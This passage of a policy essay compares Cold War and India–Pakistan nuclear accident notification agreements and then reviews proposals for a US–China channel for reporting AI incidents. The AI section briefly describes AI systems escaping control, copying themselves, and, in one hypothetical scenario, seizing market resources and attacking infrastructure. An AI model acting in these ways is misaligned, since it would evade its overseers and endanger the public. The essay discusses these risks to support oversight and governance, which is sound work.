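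The accident did not lead to a new agreement. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* attributes this mainly to politics in New Delhi. India had kept its dealings with Pakistan to a minimum since 2019, and accepting new rules after the misfire would have looked like admitting that Pakistan's criticism was justified. Indian officials could also argue that one accident did not show a pattern.

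### The conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India also suspended its participation in the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus river system. Two days after the attack, Pakistan's National Security Committee, a body of senior ministers and military chiefs, declared that Pakistan had the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India.

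The declaration claimed a right to suspend agreements but did not suspend the nuclear accident agreement. That agreement allows withdrawal on notice but has no provision for suspension. If it was still in force, the declaration alone would not have ended Pakistan's duty to notify. The declaration did show that Pakistani leaders were willing to use agreements with India to apply pressure, including agreements that reduced risks for Pakistan itself.

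India struck targets in Pakistan on the night of 6–7 May, and four days of fighting followed, with attacks on air bases in both countries. The two militaries used the hotline between their directors general of military operations during the conflict. On 10 May India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced that the Pakistani director general had called his Indian counterpart that afternoon and the two had agreed to stop firing. Zeb credits the ceasefire to the US president, Donald Trump, but also reports that the hotline was in use.

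This was one of the two hotlines named in the accident agreement. India did not use it after the missile accident of 2022, in peacetime, but it worked during the fighting in 2025, so a lack of equipment probably does not explain India's silence in 2022. Political leaders have been harder to reach. During a crisis in 2019, Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, tried to speak to his Indian counterpart, Narendra Modi. According to Zeb, the Indian side refused and suggested sending any urgent message through India's ambassador in Islamabad. RNZ's *Why a hotline is needed to help bring India and Pakistan back* argues that the two countries' leaders still lack a confidential line they trust, although their predecessors set up a hotline in 1989.

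After the Indian strikes, social media users claimed that India had hit a nuclear weapons store in Pakistan's Kirana Hills, near Sargodha air base, and caused a radiation leak. A senior Indian air force officer denied that India had struck the hills. The International Atomic Energy Agency then said that, based on the information available to it, no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked or released radiation.

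The agency's answer was good evidence against a large release, which instruments in neighbouring countries could also have detected. It was weaker evidence about the condition of Pakistan's weapons, because the agency does not inspect their storage sites. Similarly, Indian media had quoted a senior agency official as having no specific concern about the 2022 misfire, and Pakistan complained that the reports did not explain the agency's mandate, according to Arab News' *Pakistan criticizes Indian media's attempt to play down 'accidental' firing* (2022).

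If the rumour had been true, the accident agreement would have been awkward to apply. Pakistan controlled the weapons, so it would have had to warn India about damage that India had caused. Pakistani officials could have argued that damage from a deliberate strike was not an accident. They would also have had a strong military reason to hide the damage, since India would have learned from a report that it had found and damaged part of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

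### The yearly exchange of facility lists

India and Pakistan have continued to exchange lists of their nuclear facilities. In an agreement signed in 1988, they promised not to attack each other's facilities and to disclose the locations every 1 January. Officials hand over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi, according to *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities*, from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The first exchange was in 1992, and the one in January 2024 was the 33rd in a row.

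IAS Gyan's *India*, a study guide from an Indian exam-coaching site, reports that the exchange took place again on 1 January 2026. A government announcement would be better evidence, but the report is consistent with the long record. The exchange had continued through earlier crises and periods without official talks, and the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, considers the 1988 agreement the only one the two countries have always carried out.

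The lists may be of limited use. Researchers cited by the Stimson Center believe the lists omit some sites, especially those connected with weapons. Each government can therefore comply without revealing much that its rival does not already know.

The exchange of lists is also easier to sustain than a duty to report accidents. Its date is fixed, both countries hand over a list at the same moment, and each would notice immediately if the other failed to. After an accident, only one government has to disclose anything, at a time it did not choose, and it may be able to keep the event secret. India and Pakistan have kept up the exchange through a war, but that is poor evidence that either would promptly report an embarrassing accident.

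## How the texts differ, where they spread and what silence about their use can show

India and Pakistan borrowed phrases from the American–Soviet agreement of 35 years earlier, but they promised to report fewer kinds of event. France and the Soviet Union had done the same in 1976, in letters that SIPRI (1977) reprinted in its yearbook. The table below compares all four agreements. Ministers' statements about the British–Soviet agreement leave most of its terms unclear.

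| | US–Soviet, 1971 | French–Soviet, 1976 | British–Soviet, 1977 | India–Pakistan, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Agreement in nine articles | Exchange of letters with five points | Agreement in articles | Agreement in eight articles |
| Threshold | Possible detonation and a risk of nuclear war | Possible explosion and possible harmful effects on the other side | Unclear | Risk of nuclear war or of fallout harmful to both sides, limited to accidents with significant cross-border or security effects |
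| Warning-system alerts | Required if they could create a risk of war | None | Unclear | None |
| Launch notices | For launches beyond national territory towards the other side | None | Unclear | None, but a separate 2005 agreement covers ballistic missile tests |
| Channel | Washington–Moscow hotline | Élysée–Kremlin hotline | London–Moscow hotline | Hotlines between foreign secretaries and between heads of military operations |
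| Confidentiality | No clause | No clause | Unclear | Consent needed before telling others, except on environment, health or safety |
| Duration | Unlimited | Not stated | Unclear | Five years, renewable by agreement |
| Exit | No clause | No clause | Unclear | Six months' notice |

### What later drafters kept and dropped

The 1971, 1976 and 2007 texts share four promises. Each government will maintain safeguards to a standard it sets itself, report a dangerous accident immediately, avoid conduct that the other side could misread, and use a hotline for urgent messages. None of the texts contains a deadline in hours, a right of inspection or a penalty. A government that already has safeguards and a hotline therefore has little new to do to comply until it has an accident.

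The French–Soviet and India–Pakistan drafters both left out the duty to report unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems. They may have thought such reports would reveal too much, or would be of little use given France's lack of warning radars and the short flight times in South Asia. The omission matters because false alarms can be dangerous even when every weapon is under control. Nobody had lost control of a weapon in the American false alarm of 1979, so a duty to report only accidents would not have required a message.

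Both texts also omit launch notices, though India and Pakistan had already dealt with missile tests separately. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, kept adding to what they had agreed in 1971. Their 1987 agreement on risk reduction centres (in the copy held by the United Nations) and their 1988 agreement on missile launches (reproduced in Russian Life, 2009) both reaffirm the 1971 obligations by name. France and Britain do not appear to have made a similar launch agreement with Moscow.

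The differences in wording are easiest to see when the three texts are applied to the same events.

| Event | 1971 | 1976 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer fires a nuclear missile at the other country without orders, and his government knows it | Notice required | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| A burning warhead spreads plutonium across a border, with no chance of a nuclear explosion or of anyone suspecting an attack | No duty | Probably no duty | Notice required if the contamination matters for health |
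| Radar shows unidentified objects that could be an attack by the other side | Notice required | No duty | No duty |
| An unarmed missile goes astray and crosses into the other country | No clear duty in the articles, but the code words of 1976 include a message for it | No duty | Probably no duty |

None of the three texts clearly requires a notice in all four cases. The 1971 agreement covers the widest range of events that could start a war, while only the 2007 agreement clearly covers contamination alone. Two governments that decided to copy these agreements would still have to choose among quite different duties.

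### Four pairs out of 36

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. They form 36 pairs, four of which (11 per cent) have signed an accident agreement.

That percentage understates how far the idea spread, because many of the 36 pairs have little use for it. Five are bound by defence treaties: the three pairs among the United States, Britain and France, and North Korea's pairs with China and with Russia. In another seven, the two states are rivals whose forces could plausibly mistake an accident for an attack:

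- the United States, France and Britain, each with Russia
- India with Pakistan
- India with China
- the United States with China
- the United States with North Korea.

Four of these seven pairs signed agreements. The other 24 pairs include friendly states, such as the United States and Israel, and states that are on bad terms but have few forces facing each other. Which pairs count as hostile is a matter of judgement. If Britain and France also count as rivals of China and North Korea, and Pakistan as a rival of Israel, there are twelve hostile pairs, and a third of them have agreements.

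Of the 36 pairs, 21 include China, North Korea or Israel, and none of those 21 appears to have an accident agreement. All four agreements are among the 15 pairs formed by the other six states.

China turned down American approaches in the early 1970s, and its votes at the United Nations a few years later suggest that it objected to much more than the terms on offer. China and Albania cast the only votes against two General Assembly resolutions on disarmament (SIPRI, 1978). One, passed by 120 votes to 2 in December 1977, asked which states would help test a standard form for reporting military spending. The other urged Washington and Moscow to press ahead with limiting their strategic weapons. A government that voted against testing a reporting form was unlikely to promise immediate reports of its own nuclear accidents.

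China later became more willing to exchange some information. In 2009 it and Russia agreed to notify each other of launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. This is the nearest equivalent to the accident agreements that involves China, but it covers planned events rather than accidents. India and China have also made agreements about troops and exercises near their disputed border, the first in 1993, but none covers nuclear weapon accidents.

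North Korea has no comparable arrangement with the United States. Officers of the American-led UN Command can telephone the North Korean side at the border village of Panmunjom, but neither side is obliged to use that line to report anything about nuclear weapons.

Israel has a different difficulty, because its government neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and promising to report accidents with them would amount to confirmation. Its main adversaries in the region also have no nuclear weapons, so an agreement between two nuclear-armed states would not cover the countries Israel is most likely to fight.

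### Why these four pairs signed

The simplest explanation is practical need. *Beyond the Bilateral* (Zubenko, 2025) describes how British officials justified their nuclear force as a separate centre of decision in Europe that the Soviet Union would have to take into account. If Soviet commanders believed this, they could not rely on Washington to explain a British missile. Practical need also fits the way the agreements cluster among rivals. But it does not explain why Britain did not sign until nine years after it had missile submarines, or why the United States and China have gone so long without an agreement.

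An existing hotline made an agreement easier. The United States set up a hotline to Moscow in 1963 and reached an accident agreement in 1971, France did the same in 1966 and 1976, and Britain in 1967 and 1977, according to a list a British minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1982). India and Pakistan also had working lines before their 2007 agreement. But the gaps of eight to ten years between the hotlines to Moscow and the agreements suggest that something else prompted each agreement. The United States and China have had a direct line between their leaders since the late 1990s but have not reached an accident agreement.

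None of these agreements removed a weapon or opened a base to inspectors, which helps to explain why nothing stopped the four pairs from signing. But this explanation has the same weakness, because the wording would have demanded just as little of most of the 32 pairs that did not sign. How much an agreement demands also depends on who is signing, as the Israeli case shows.

Soviet promotion explains much of the agreements' spread in Europe, because Washington's refusal of 1972 left Moscow with separate agreements as the only way to bring in other countries. One possible Soviet motive was to set a precedent for including British and French forces in arms control, but Zubenko's chronology makes this less convincing for 1976 than for 1972. The Soviet delegation pressed the issue hardest before the Vladivostok summit of November 1974 and then put less emphasis on it, and the French letters came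 twenty months after the summit. Soviet diplomats raised the demand again in the talks on intermediate-range missiles, so they had not abandoned it. India and Pakistan signed their agreement more than fifteen years after the Soviet Union ceased to exist, so Soviet promotion does not explain it.

Prestige fits more of the evidence. Zubenko argues that Britain and France both built nuclear weapons partly to gain political weight and autonomy in a world run by two superpowers. An agreement with Moscow on the same subject as the American one gave each of them a little of both. The French attitude to the Geneva disarmament talks also supports this explanation. SIPRI reported in 1978 that the permanent American and Soviet chairmanship of the main committee there had come to look like an obstacle to bringing in France and China. France had been willing to sign the accident agreement as Moscow's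 equal, but it would not sit on a committee that the two superpowers chaired, and in January 1978 its government proposed replacing the committee.

India and Pakistan gained a different sort of recognition. In the preamble to the 2007 text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the two governments recognise that both have "national measures including Command and Control structures" to guard against accidents. India's signature on that statement was valuable to Pakistan, whose nuclear controls other governments had doubted. But it is hard to test whether prestige explains the agreement, because almost any agreement with a major rival confers some.

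There is little sign of domestic pressure outside Britain. In Britain, the visible pressure came from one persistent MP, Frank Allaun, whose questions in Hansard drew no commitment from ministers. Public opinion seems to have mattered more after the signing. By December 1982, women were protesting at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England, against the American cruise missiles due to arrive there. Ministers then used the accident agreements to reassure Parliament.

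Four cases are too few to distinguish between this many explanations, especially when three share a signatory. Most likely, need determined which pairs of countries were candidates, while hotlines and low cost removed the practical obstacles. The candidates that signed were those in which both governments also saw some political advantage in agreeing publicly, which the Chinese government did not in the 1970s.

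### Ministers' statements, tests of the line and accident notices

The fullest official description of how the European agreements would work came in the House of Commons debate of 14 December 1982. Michael McNair-Wilson, a Conservative MP, said that, according to the Soviet news agency Novosti, Moscow would retaliate instantly if one of the new American missiles in Europe were fired at the Soviet Union by accident. He asked what would happen if a Soviet SS-20 missile were fired by accident. Peter Blaker, the defence minister who replied, referred to "elaborate procedures" agreed between Moscow and each of the three Western nuclear powers, all involving the hotline. He also disputed Novosti's claim that a missile from western Europe would arrive in six minutes.

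The Novosti threat exposed a weakness that no drafting can remove, which is that a notice that a launch was accidental is useful only if the government receiving it waits before firing back. Blaker did not address this. When the Labour MP Stan Newens raised the danger of accidents again, Blaker answered that there were "very effective arrangements between the countries concerned, which are regularly tested".

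"Tested" could mean that operators sent routine messages to check that the teleprinters worked, or that officials rehearsed the whole procedure with an imaginary accident. Routine messages are far more likely, since a hotline needs them anyway and a joint rehearsal would have required Soviet officers to act out the loss of a nuclear weapon. A routine message shows that the machines work and that someone is on duty at the other end, but not how quickly a submarine commander's report would reach the prime minister or whether ministers would agree to pass it on. Blaker was also speaking of all three Western powers, so his answer is not specific evidence about the British line.

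In July 1984 another defence minister, John Stanley, told Parliament that the London–Moscow hotline "can be used" for any occurrence open to misinterpretation (Hansard, 1984). Like Blaker, he did not mention any accident notice, sent or received. Their silence is weak evidence that there were none, because the MPs had asked what procedures existed, not whether anyone had used them.

No publicly available archive, memoir or official statement appears to record an accident notice between Moscow and either Paris or London. Russia does not seem to have published anything about notices under either agreement. Zubenko lists the "re-establishment" of military contacts and notification systems among the measures that matter to Paris and London, and expects these measures to depend on a settlement in Ukraine. The word "re-establishment" suggests that some channels have fallen out of use, but Zubenko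 does not name the 1976 and 1977 agreements in that passage.

Messages on the American line have sometimes become public. The line was used in the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, and Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* records that President Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against interfering in the American election by hacking. Neither use was about a nuclear accident. American officials had reason to be proud of both, and would have had much less reason to publicise a message admitting they had lost control of a warhead.

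Accidents did happen in all these countries. SIPRI's 1977 yearbook, which drew only on open sources, has separate tables of Soviet nuclear weapon accidents and of Soviet, British and French nuclear weapon incidents. The American tables fill about nine pages and the British table about one. The United States had far more weapons, but it also disclosed more, so the difference is weak evidence of which country handled its weapons more safely.

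Many accidents would not have reached the notification threshold. In February 2009 the British missile submarine HMS *Vanguard* and the French missile submarine *Le Triomphant* collided while on patrol in the Atlantic. Both countries had accident agreements with Moscow. The French–Soviet letters required notice only if the collision could have set off a warhead, and nobody seems to have suspected Russia of causing it.

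### A calculation from the absence of notices

No notice under the three later agreements is publicly known. By December 2026 the French agreement had existed for 50.4 years, the British one for 49.2 and the Indian–Pakistani one for 19.8. If all three stayed in force throughout, they had covered about 119 pair-years, where a pair-year is one pair of states spending one year under its agreement.

Suppose that publicly visible notices occur at random, at the same constant rate for each pair. The chance of seeing none in 119 pair-years is then e^(−119r), where r is the rate per pair per year. This chance falls to 5 per cent when 119r is about 3, which gives:

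r = 3 ÷ 119 ≈ 0.025

The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore 2.5 per cent per pair per year. If the true rate were higher, the chance of going this long without a visible notice would be less than one in twenty. At the bound, each pair would produce a visible notice about once in 40 years, and the three pairs together about once in 13. The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero.

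The uncertain status of the India–Pakistan agreement hardly affects the result. If it lapsed in February 2022, the total falls to just under 115 pair-years and the bound rises to 2.6 per cent.

Secrecy affects the bound far more. If only one notice in ten ever becomes public, the 119 pair-years of observation count as only about 12, and the upper bound on all notices, including secret ones, is 3 ÷ 11.9, or 25 per cent per pair per year. Each pair could then have sent a notice every four years, or about 30 in total over the life of the three agreements, and the public silence would still not be especially surprising. If only one notice in a hundred becomes public, the bound is ten times higher.

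A one-in-ten chance that a notice would become public may not be too low an estimate. The American–Soviet list of ATOM code words probably stayed secret for 37 years, although it contained only procedures. A notice would describe a failure with an actual weapon, and the 2007 agreement restricts what India and Pakistan may tell others about the notices they receive.

Delay has a similar effect even when governments eventually release everything. If notices become public only after thirty years, silence is informative only about the period before December 1996. That period includes about 20 years of the French agreement, 19 of the British and none of the Indian–Pakistani. The bound therefore rises to about 7.6 per cent and no longer covers South Asia.

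The number of visible notices depends on how often accidents meet the threshold, how often governments report them, and how often the reports become public. A lack of visible notices limits only how large the product of these three rates could be. The table gives three invented cases with the same product.

| Invented case | Qualifying accidents per pair per year | Share reported | Share of notices made public | Expected visible notices in 119 pair-years |
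|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents are rare and every notice becomes public | 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 2.4 |
| Governments conceal most accidents from each other | 0.2 | 10% | 100% | 2.4 |
| Governments report every accident but keep most notices secret | 0.2 | 100% | 10% | 2.4 |

The chance of no visible notice is about 9 per cent in each case, but the agreements would be performing very differently. In the first case, the three pairs would have had two or three qualifying accidents in half a century and reported them all. In the second, they would have had about 24 and hidden some 21 of them from each other. In the third, they would have exchanged about 24 warnings with almost nobody else knowing, and the agreements would have been a considerable success.

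The agreements' thresholds for notification are high, so it is plausible that few accidents qualified. Governments also sometimes stay silent, as India did after its missile misfire in 2022, although its agreement with Pakistan probably did not require a notice. The assumption of a constant accident rate is doubtful too, because crews move and assemble weapons more often in a crisis. Accidents could therefore cluster in a few months, which would make a long quiet period less reassuring than the calculation implies.

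Researchers could learn more by finding a known accident after 1976 that clearly met the threshold of one of these agreements, then looking for the notice that should have followed. A notice should have left a copy at both ends of the hotline, so either government's archives could contain it.

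## Proposals for a US–China channel on AI incidents

In 1971 Henry Kissinger offered China a nuclear accident agreement, but China never signed one. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working or explained what would go through it.

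### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed them again in Beijing two years later. After the summit, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

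Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. The American side proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept export controls on advanced chips out of the talks. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, in a statement that Global Times carried on 24 September in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*.

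Xi was in the United States on a state visit that week. Afterwards, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) that the two countries would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used almost the same words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

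Both governments promised a hotline, but neither government's text requires notification or defines an AI incident. On 10 November, Bessent described the plan as a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

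Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. The Reuters report on the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), does not mention the incident channel. The two governments had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether it took place. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

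Some aggregator websites have published unconfirmed reports of a US–China AI "safety pact", or of a February 2026 "accord". China's list of the September results includes the dialogue and the planned channel but no pact. Elmgren and Koh also wrote after the May summit that no dedicated channel for urgent AI incidents existed.

### Three designs

Researchers have proposed three designs that are much more detailed than the official texts. In 2024 Ruhl proposed an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the 1971 US–Soviet agreement. The other two come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings between the two governments. Elmgren and Koh describe a channel for urgent notices and label their recommendations provisional.

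| | Ruhl | Godek and Elmgren | Elmgren and Koh | Channel agreed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | Malfunctioning military systems and dangerous behaviour by advanced civilian models; possibly also advance notice of major training runs and new military systems | Left to the dialogue to define | Misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended cross-border effects | "AI incidents", undefined |
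| Threshold | None given | Left to the dialogue | Danger to life or property that requires an urgent, large-scale response | Not public; the US proposal was a threat to national security |
| Who sends and receives | National leaders or militaries, on existing hotlines or a new one | Procedures to be agreed, with existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world | US State Department and Chinese foreign ministry, each with a technical agency | Not public |
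| Duty to notify | Yes, if it follows the 1971 model | Depends on the procedures | None; notices are voluntary | None stated |
| Other countries | No place | No place | None at first, but possible later | No place |

Ruhl gives two scenarios. In one, an American autonomous weapon loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that the weapon's actions are unintended. This closely resembles a nuclear accident, because only the government that owns the weapon knows that it has lost control. In the other, China learns that an AI system built by a company in a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to break into critical infrastructure. China calls the United States, and the two may have only minutes to act. Here China is reporting on someone else's system, and in 1971 American negotiators removed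 Soviet wording that suggested reports of this kind.

Ruhl also suggests advance notice of major training runs, comparing it to the missile launch notices in the 1971 agreement. The comparison is weak, since a rival can often detect a missile launch by radar, so announcing one gives away little. Outsiders usually cannot see a training run, and they would learn from a notice when a competitor was building its next model.

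Godek and Elmgren would have the two governments do four things together:

- develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely exchange information on risks, incidents and domestic rules
- establish procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consult after an incident and review what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, each with its own lead agencies. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. Post-incident review would go further than the optional consultations in the 1971 and 2007 nuclear agreements.

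Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. However, China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in 2024. A similar dialogue on AI might also be unavailable during a crisis, even if it resumed afterwards.

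Elmgren and Koh offer the most complete design. It covers only discrete events, not slow problems such as a model whose performance gradually declines. It also excludes clearly hostile acts attributed to a state, which they would leave to other mechanisms. Governments would use a standard form to send technical facts, without accusations or intelligence. The channel would have three tiers of use, based on an industry group's distinctions between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

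The State Department would lead for the United States because it already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center link with Moscow. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers, would provide the expertise. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, or the regulator could lead instead. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because they expect political disputes to disrupt military channels more easily.

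In practice the talks began with Bessent and He, who lead their countries' trade negotiations. This gives the channel senior civilian backing but places it alongside disputes over tariffs and chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The leaders still met, which is mildly encouraging, though a meeting between presidents is harder to cancel than an exchange between technical staff.

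### Which incidents would count

The 1971 agreement had a fairly clear trigger for notification, the possible detonation of a nuclear weapon. AI incidents have no equivalent trigger and are far more frequent. *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss about AI?"), a commentary published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, cites a count by CLTR, a British research organisation, of 306 incidents of AI systems escaping control in July 2026. If one in a hundred of these qualified for notification, a channel would carry about three notices a month, whereas no notice under the three later nuclear agreements is publicly known.

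A low threshold could therefore overload officials with minor notices, but it would also give them practice and make each message less alarming. Elmgren and Koh try to get these benefits without overloading officials by reserving incident notices for emergencies and having staff exchange other information routinely.

According to Huxiu, the main unsettled question is who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. The same commentary cites a CNN report that shows why this matters. In spring 2026, during the conflict with Iran, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. American aircraft had taken off for an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the chatbot's assessment and the military called off the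 mission. The Pentagon declined to comment.

If CNN's account is right, an AI error nearly caused a military confrontation between the two countries. Ruhl's proposal could cover the incident because it includes military systems and aims to prevent unintended escalation. The incident would probably fall below Elmgren and Koh's threshold, because the analyst caught the error before it required a large-scale response. Under the American proposal from September, US officials could have decided that a corrected mistake threatened nobody's security, though Chinese officials would surely have disagreed. The United States would also have had to volunteer that it had almost boarded a Chinese ship by mistake. The nuclear agreements have the same weakness with near misses.

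In October Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November US–China AI dialogue discuss?"). The account called for the two governments to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. This is more demanding than the voluntary channel that Elmgren and Koh propose. The commentary draws on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators, but it is not a statement of government policy, and Chinese officials may not accept penalties that would also apply to China.

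### Unanswered calls

The most common objection to any US–China hotline is that China may not answer. The two countries have a line between their leaders, established in 1998, and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries, added in 2008. Elmgren and Koh report that American calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left the military line unused during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Even in normal conditions, setting up a call on the military line takes 48 hours' notice.

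The record includes at least one apparent success. In late 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, reportedly used the military line to assure his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. Most hotline use is secret, as Ruhl points out, so the publicly known failures may not be typical.

In 1999, 2001 and 2022, China was angry about something the United States had done, and refused to talk as a way of showing it. An American warning that a dangerous model had escaped control would be different, because China would need the information. A written notice is also easier to accept than a call, because a duty officer can receive it without a general or a president having to speak to an adversary.

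The balloon incident is more worrying. China said the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course, but it did not use its hotline with the United States to explain this. India likewise did not use its hotline with Pakistan after accidentally firing a missile in 2022.

Ruhl replies that past silence makes it more important to build a shared habit of using hotlines. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking". Elmgren and Koh would build that habit through regular exchanges outside emergencies. Staff who correspond every month would know whom to contact and how to read a technical message. But China could suspend those exchanges in a dispute, as it suspended the maritime talks, so routine contact would help more with unfamiliarity than with deliberate silence.

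Elmgren and Koh also worry that China could demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms. They think this is less likely if both governments fear the same incidents, and they see signs that they do. In the United States, Anthropic's decision to release its powerful Mythos model only to a limited group appears to have pushed the Trump administration towards stronger oversight. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned of "technological loss of control".

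### Fear of revealing too much

Sending a notice reveals to a rival what went wrong, and often what the sender's technology can do. If an American company reported that thieves had copied its best model, China would learn that the company's security had failed and that a copy was circulating. If China reported that one of its systems had broken out of a test, American officials would learn something about the system's abilities.

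Some American supporters of talks see this as an advantage. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who said that talks on AI safety offered Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for American participation, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to disclose as little as possible. Mutual accusations make this problem worse. On 20 November Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

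Elmgren and Koh would keep notices voluntary and limit them to technical facts about the incident. A government could then warn that a stolen model was attacking hospitals without explaining how the model worked. The United States and China could also borrow the confidentiality rule from the India–Pakistan agreement of 2007. That rule would stop China from publicising an American warning, but China could still learn from the warning.

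Making notices voluntary eases governments' fear of disclosure, because they can choose not to report an incident. It also makes the channel less useful, because the incidents most worth reporting may be the ones that reveal the most.

Excluding hostile acts by states is also difficult because, when an AI system attacks a power grid, investigators may need weeks to establish whether a criminal group or a government directed it. The government under attack would have to decide whether to use the channel before it knew who was responsible. The 1971 agreement handled similar uncertainty by covering any "unexplained" incident that met its conditions. Elmgren and Koh exclude only clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state, so their proposal could also cover unexplained incidents, but officials may hesitate to ask a suspected attacker for help.

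### What companies know

Governments own nuclear weapons, and their officers report accidents up the chain of command, but companies build and run the most advanced AI models. An employee may be the first to notice that a model has copied itself or been stolen, and the company's lawyers and executives may want to investigate before telling anyone. A government cannot use the channel to report an incident that it doesn't yet know about.

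The delay within a country could be longer than the delay between governments. Someone at the company must recognise the incident, the company must tell an official, and the official must reach the agency that runs the channel. That agency must then decide whether the incident meets the threshold. Foreign ministries can speed up only the last step.

The American proposals would connect companies to the channel through agencies that already deal with them. CAISI has agreements with major American developers to evaluate their models before release, and the Cyberspace Administration of China oversees security assessments of Chinese models. These contacts give officials people to call, but a test before release will not detect an accident that happens months later. Godek and Elmgren would also put industry representatives in the dialogue's subgroups. That would help officials write definitions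 that engineers can apply, though companies might be reluctant to describe their failures in front of competitors.

Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that systems for reporting incidents within both countries remain underdeveloped. They still recommend starting on the channel now, because negotiations take time and AI risks are growing quickly. This is a persuasive reason to choose contacts and agree on a form, but a less persuasive reason to rely on the channel. If Chinese officials received no warning, they could not tell whether the US government was hiding an incident or did not know about it.

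### A channel for only two countries

Elmgren and Koh want to begin with the United States and China because those countries lead in advanced AI and because fewer participants mean lower costs and fewer competing agendas. They would design the channel so that others could take part "as conditions allow", but do not specify the conditions or which countries would join first.

Ruhl's second scenario shows the main problem with a two-country channel. A company in a third country loses control of its AI system. That country's government is best placed to get the facts and order a shutdown, but it is not part of the channel. Washington and Beijing could share only what they had learned from outside, perhaps by spying. Elmgren and Koh's proposed channel excludes intelligence, so the two governments might not be able to use it to share even that information.

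The two governments also differ on how widely AI rules should apply. In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, urged China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a voice. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A duty to report incidents would not by itself restrict what American companies could build, so Trump could in principle accept a wider notification system while rejecting global limits on the technology.

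## Ways to extend AI incident notification to more countries

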